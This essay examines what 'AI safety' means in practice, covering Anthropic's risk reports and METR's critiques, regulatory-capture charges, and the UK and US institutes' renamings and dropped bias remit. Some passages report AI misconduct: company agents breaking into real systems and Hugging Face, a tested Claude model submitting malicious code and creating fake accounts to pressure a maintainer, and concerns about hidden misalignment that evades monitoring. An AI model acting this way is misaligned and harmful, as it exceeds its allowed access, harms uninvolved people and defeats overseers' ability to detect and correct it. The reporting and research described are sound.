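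In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026), writing as So8res, accepts that it may be hard to say what is right for someone who thinks a dangerous race is unstoppable. But he argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence in those circumstances has an even greater duty to try to change them. His complaint is about effort, and Amodei's list partly answers it, though the two men disagree about how much effort would be enough.

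### What would make a company safe?

"Anthropic is a safe AI company" could be a claim about how the company behaves, how it compares with its rivals, or what effects its actions have.

A company's behaviour is the easiest thing to check. Outsiders can see whether it published the tests it promised or released a model before finishing them. But they need a standard to judge it by, and Anthropic wrote its own. A company that writes its own standard can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. A law the company did not write would be a firmer standard.

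The phrase "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" compares a company with its rivals, and the comparison could well be true. It still wouldn't show that the company is safe, or that the world is better off for having it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other developers have a 10% chance between them of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic enters with a 3% risk of its own, and its example leads the others to cut theirs to 6%. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97), or about 8.8%, which is below the original 10%, so the race to the top has worked. If the others only cut theirs to 8%, the total is about 10.8%. Anthropic is then by far the most careful company, but everyone is in more danger than if it had never existed. Competition might also make its rivals hurry, which would raise the risk further.

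Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They could believe this without thinking Anthropic is careless, because the company that builds the most powerful models might be the most likely to cause a disaster even if it took the most care.

People ultimately care about results, and for ordinary failures these can be counted. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because the search had skipped some of the records. It then searched 481 million records, using a first filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. These figures, from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026),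 are more informative than a slogan, although one Claude model was checking the work of others.

Counting past catastrophes is an almost useless way to estimate a company's risk of causing one. Anthropic has existed for about five years and hasn't caused a catastrophe. If the yearly chance had been constant, that record would rule out only a chance above about 45% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The models have also changed so much that the early years are weak evidence about the next one.

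### Claims that someone can check

An engineer would ask for a narrower claim, about a particular system and danger. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use, and that it would review a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. It also said that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anyone with access could test that claim by timing it. But a system can pass the test and still be dangerous if nobody realizes in time that the order is needed.

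Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. In the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, Anthropic argues for eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic can dispute one claim without deciding whether Anthropic is a good company.

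The third claim, for example, is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the details of how these models were trained, and the results of their alignment tests. None of the four alone supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If each divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three, four independent arguments divide them by 81. But if all four rest largely on the fact that models behave well when observed, together they divide the odds by little more than three.

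METR, the evaluator that tested OpenAI's coding model, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

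So METR accepted the conclusion but doubted many of the reasons for it. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are weak, it will rise as later models become more capable, unless something else improves with them. A more capable model gives fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, but it would also be better at sabotage if it attempted it.

In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had also raised its rating of misalignment risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, had judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025, and by August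 2026 the company called it "low". The company could have kept the earlier rating if it had cared only about its image.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would usually have to step aside. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators like METR the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

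The objection is a fair reason to discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, but not its complaint that the evidence is inadequate, since friendship would have made METR less likely to complain. Cotra's more basic worry is that independent auditors can't do much yet, because companies don't make standard, structured claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

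### Does talk of safety buy favourable rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests at the public's expense. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in an essay as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. On this account, the company frightens politicians into passing rules that it can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

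Amodei (2025) answered within days in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing how much he agreed with the administration about using AI to help people. A better reply is that a firm that wanted to crush small competitors would have asked for a different law from SB 53, which Anthropic supported. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would ruin a start-up with revenue of $5 million, but that start-up is exempt, and the companies that must comply would spend less than 2% of their revenue.

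The company's stance has probably also hurt it. It warned in its share prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning doesn't prove much, but Sacks's attack had already shown that the risk was real.

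A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 gives the charge more support. It would have overridden much state law and, according to Calvin, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A large developer would want roughly this, a single national rulebook with a high bar for intervention, but someone might also write it in the hope of getting any bill through a Congress that disliked regulation.

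Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, while many signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement think it wants too little, yet they give their complaints nearly the same name. Both could be right that the company acts in its own interest, but its proposals can't be both too strict and too lax about the same thing. To test the charge of self-interest, one can ask who would pay for each proposal, who would be exempt, and whether the company would still want it if its rivals' costs matched its own. Even a proposal that fails this test may be worth adopting. A law requiring airbags would increase the profits of a carmaker that already fits them, but it would also save lives.

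## Governments: renamed institutes and who is heard

In 2025, three official bodies that study advanced AI dropped "safety" from their names: Britain's institute, its American counterpart and the international network that links them. Governments publish remits and budgets, so these changes are an unusually good chance to find out whether the word affects anything besides the bodies' names.

### What the ministers wrote

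The British body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce before it had "safety" in its title, with the same purpose throughout, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025.

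The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 AI order created the body to develop tests and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network changed its name that December.

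| Body | Remit with "safety" in the name | Remit without it |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Misuse; societal impacts, including bias and discrimination; system safety and security; loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, and risks "from the models themselves"; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| US institute | Tests and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI | "Demonstrable risks" to national security; foreign AI systems; voluntary standards; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
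| International network | Research, testing, guidance and inclusion, all to advance "AI safety" | The science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |

The two national remits shrank in different ways. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) excluded the subject of bias but kept the possibility that AI systems might themselves become the danger. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* instead set a standard of evidence, directing CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves little room for dangers that nobody has yet seen. Lutnick also complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He was accusing others of misusing a term of approval, which he then used himself when he promised that AI would remain secure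 to "our national security standards".

The network has the same ten members as before, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. Its founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), uses "AI safety" in almost every paragraph. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses "safety" only in the network's old name and doesn't use "inclusion". The stated reason for the change was the network's "evolving priorities".

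The new name has some merit. When Britain founded its institute, it promised not to designate any AI system as "safe", and a body that never certifies safety can fairly describe its work as measurement. The network also didn't make its members rename their own institutes. Singapore and Canada each still had an "AI Safety Institute" in 2026, judging by the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

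### Had bias ever been a priority?

The British government claimed it was only making the name fit the work. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. A ministerial statement ten days later, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), referred to "the priorities they have always focussed on". A spokesperson for Kyle's department went furthest, saying in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

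On bias, the department's own founding paper contradicts this. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a box headed "Evaluation priorities" lists "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". (It doesn't list freedom of speech.) The institute also invited grant applications on such topics, according to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025).

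One document does support the government's position. Its introduction to the Bletchley summit, from the same autumn, argued that existing national and international processes were the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and discrimination. The UK government was therefore telling summit guests that bias should be handled elsewhere while preparing an institute with bias on its list. If the staff spent most of their time on weapons and hacking, the new name brought the manifest concept into line with the operative one. Hogarth would then be roughly right about the work, but the spokesperson would still be wrong about the priorities.

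Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear who would now deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government stops asking what training data companies use, the largest internet platforms will decide for themselves.

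Kyle's letter partly answers Birtwistle by saying that other parts of the department work on bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But that scheme funds people who develop remedies. The institute can test leading models before the public gets them, and the letter doesn't say who will look for bias at that stage.

The institute's list of partners also changed. The 2023 paper said that the institute's work on societal impacts would build on that of the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and two research programmes on responsible AI. Kyle's letter mentions none of them and instead names the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the "national security community". This is the clearest sign in these documents that a particular group lost standing, though a mention in a plan doesn't prove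 that anyone was consulted.

### The words Washington told researchers to drop

The American government went further and changed the words that outside scientists could use. In early March 2025, NIST sent the institute's partners an updated research agreement that reportedly instructed them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous version had strongly encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update. By April, the directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

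This is close to Albergotti's 2024 forecast that conservatives might come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". People who feared extinction and people who measured racial bias had spent years explaining that they worked in different fields, but NIST removed the names of both fields in the same instruction.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying "woke" AI. It defined partisan bias as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", which it called "an existential threat to reliable AI", Michigan Public (2025) reported. Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", although "fairness" had been suspect in a research agreement that March. His use of the word looks like one of Stevenson's persuasive definitions. It still expresses praise, but for a model without certain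 political ideas, whereas fairness researchers had meant one that treats groups of people equally.

A critic writing for Tech Policy Press calls this redefining neutrality "through a political lens". The administration also planned to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. The order's defenders can fairly say that a chatbot shouldn't bend facts to suit anybody's politics. But the order names only faults associated with one side, and a company that wants federal contracts has to satisfy the government's idea of neutrality even if it disagrees.

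Some conservatives thought the new names changed too little. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, complained that the administration had "simply rebranded" the American institute instead of dismantling it.

### Did the work change?

Britain's institute grew after it dropped "safety" from its name. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its progress report. By 2026 the renamed AI Security Institute had, by its own account, more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

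The institute's research areas in 2026 include alignment, control, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them, so Meyer was wrong to think in February 2025 that it no longer appeared to be concerned about AI running amok. It also launched a funding programme called the Alignment Project. In the announcement, reported by Greenberg, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control". Hogarth spoke of open questions in "technical AI safety" when launching another fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

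Although the institute has "security" in its name, in October 2026 it published a study of alignment in the old sense of the word. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examines one of the institute's own tests, from July, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

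Some of the research on social harms also continued. The institute still studies how AI can change people's opinions, which was part of "societal impacts" in 2023, and it published a large study of persuasion in *Science*. Bias and discrimination are not on its current list of research areas. The renaming therefore seems to have removed roughly what Kyle said it would, though it's hard to know how much work on bias the institute was doing before.

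CAISI is in a much weaker position. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the exchange rate in that article, the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

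The institute's troubles began before it was renamed. In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, its director left, its staff were kept away from the Paris AI summit, and NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people. Its defenders were already avoiding arguments about safety for its own sake, presumably because they guessed that other arguments would work better on this administration. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the harm to "our national security would be immense", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in Axios (2025) that the cuts would undermine American leadership in AI.

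Whatever their names, both institutes need companies' permission to access their models, and the British institute has no regulatory power to demand it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the British institute access to its model Mythos, which no other government body outside America received. By September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly going to withhold new models from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

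### Two official meanings of "safe"

The renamings show which subjects governments dropped. Two American texts show how much can depend on the definition of "safe". In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House asked for "safe and effective" systems, while California's 2024 bill SB 1047 aimed for "safe and secure innovation". Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

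Suppose a company spends $200 million training a language model and sells it to employers to rank job applicants. SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on essential infrastructure. To comply, the company writes a safety plan, builds a way to shut the model down, and confirms that it can't help anyone make a weapon. The company never checks how the model treats older applicants, and the model ranks them below equally qualified younger ones. The model satisfies SB 1047 but not the Blueprint, which treats discrimination as a harm that developers must test for.

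A rival trains an equally large model for the same purpose. It tests the rankings on thousands of past applications, closes the gap between age groups, pays for an independent audit and lets rejected applicants appeal to a person. But it has no way to shut the model down, and it has never asked whether someone could use the model to attack a power grid. That model does well by the Blueprint and breaks SB 1047. (The Blueprint also asked developers to guard against foreseeable misuse, so a strict reader might fail the second model on both. Few people would foresee an attack on a power grid when they test hiring software, though.)

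Neither text ever had legal force, because the Blueprint was voluntary and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The AI ethics community makes a similar objection to the catastrophic conception of safety. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, so its definition may not have been the reason for the veto.

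California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It still focuses on catastrophes, but "safe" is gone from its title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 also requires less of companies, mostly that they publish their plans and report incidents, and this is a more likely reason it passed than the change of title.

### Who gets a hearing

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind). On 28 November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about the risks of AI and planned to speak to Altman within days, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute did not yet have "safety" in its name when Sunak held his meeting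 and had lost the word by the time of Burnham's calls, so the label can hardly explain why both men turned to the same three people. The three run the companies that build the most powerful models, and they know things about those models that nobody outside the companies does.

Summit invitations are better evidence that words have power. Both camps were on the government's list of participants at Bletchley, which included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute as well as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. But the agenda was "frontier AI safety", and the government had already said that bias was a matter for other forums. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the people AI affects most. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London when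 she asked "is that not existential for her?" about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

So someone can attend a meeting and still find that their subject isn't on the agenda. The word "frontier" probably narrowed the agenda as much as "safety" did, because a biased hiring tool may run on quite an old model.

In Congress the complaint is about staff. Brendan Bordelon reported for Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention towards the risk of extinction. A fellow doesn't necessarily share a donor's views, and outside bodies have long paid for experts in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has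 placed scientists there since 1973. A neutral observer would worry if most of the advisers on one subject depended on one donor. Someone could test whether the fellows had any effect by comparing the bills and witnesses of offices that had one with those of similar offices that didn't. Horizon recruits for "emerging technology", so the fellows owed their access to money and a shortage of congressional staff who understood AI, rather than to the word "safety".

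Critics can pick witness lists to support either side. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of whom take catastrophic risks very seriously. Later that year the Senate held nine private forums on AI. One had "doomsday scenarios" in its title, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Guests at the first forum included Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who both work on AI's present harms. Neither list addresses Rob Lee's complaint that security specialists were absent from a 2026 briefing.

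Expert panels in Britain draw mostly on AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. The institute's advisory board consists of "national security and machine learning leaders", including Bengio. In 2023, before the institute was renamed, the UK government described the board in almost the same way, as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, used to lead a team at OpenAI and became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

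People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former adviser on AI to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A company that employs the prime minister's former adviser will probably be heard whichever word the government prefers.

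### What the label can explain

Research on loss of control grew in Britain after the institute there dropped "safety" from its name, so the research does not seem to have depended on the word. In America it probably did suffer, but so did much else at NIST after the election of Trump, who wanted less regulation and fewer civil servants. His victory explains the cuts as well as the banned words and the new name, so the cuts can't be attributed to the renaming.

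Politics may also explain the timing in Britain. Kyle announced the change in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. US Vice-President JD Vance had just told the summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Meyer saw the change as part of a strategy of aligning with Trump. The government gave other reasons for not signing. Its press release on the renaming also announced a partnership with Anthropic, so commercial hopes may have influenced the decision too.

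The agent incidents of 2026 then drew more attention to loss of control than any title had. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Onwurah asked the government what this meant for the UK's "AI safety framework", whether companies should have to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She was still using the word "safety" eighteen months after Kyle had dropped it from the institute's name.

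The label therefore plays a smaller role, mostly to the disadvantage of people who study bias. They lost a line in the British institute's remit and a clause in the American research agreement that had strongly encouraged their work. Even here, the ministers seem to have decided against the work before they changed the words. But removing the clause can have its own effect, because a scientist who wants to test a model for discrimination can no longer cite it when a manager asks why the project belongs in the programme. She might still be able to run the same tests by describing them as work on accuracy across different populations, in which case the ban would have changed little except the wording.

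### The official vocabulary at the end of 2026

By late 2026 British ministers were saying "safety" again. In an October announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he hoped Britain would lead the world in "AI safety and security". On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

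Burnham's office listed four "guardrails" for the compact. The first is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes alignment and control without using either term. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. None of the four mentions bias or discrimination, and only the last is vague enough to include them.

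Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had asked the institute to publish. The two directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the same hearing, Burnham said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He needed both the words "safety" and "security" to cover these dangers, and the same institute advises him on both.

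Trump's language also changed that autumn, though less steadily. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner, using a term that the existential-risk community had spent two decades trying to get politicians to take seriously. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had become somewhat more willing to treat the danger as real, but his position on regulation had hardly changed.
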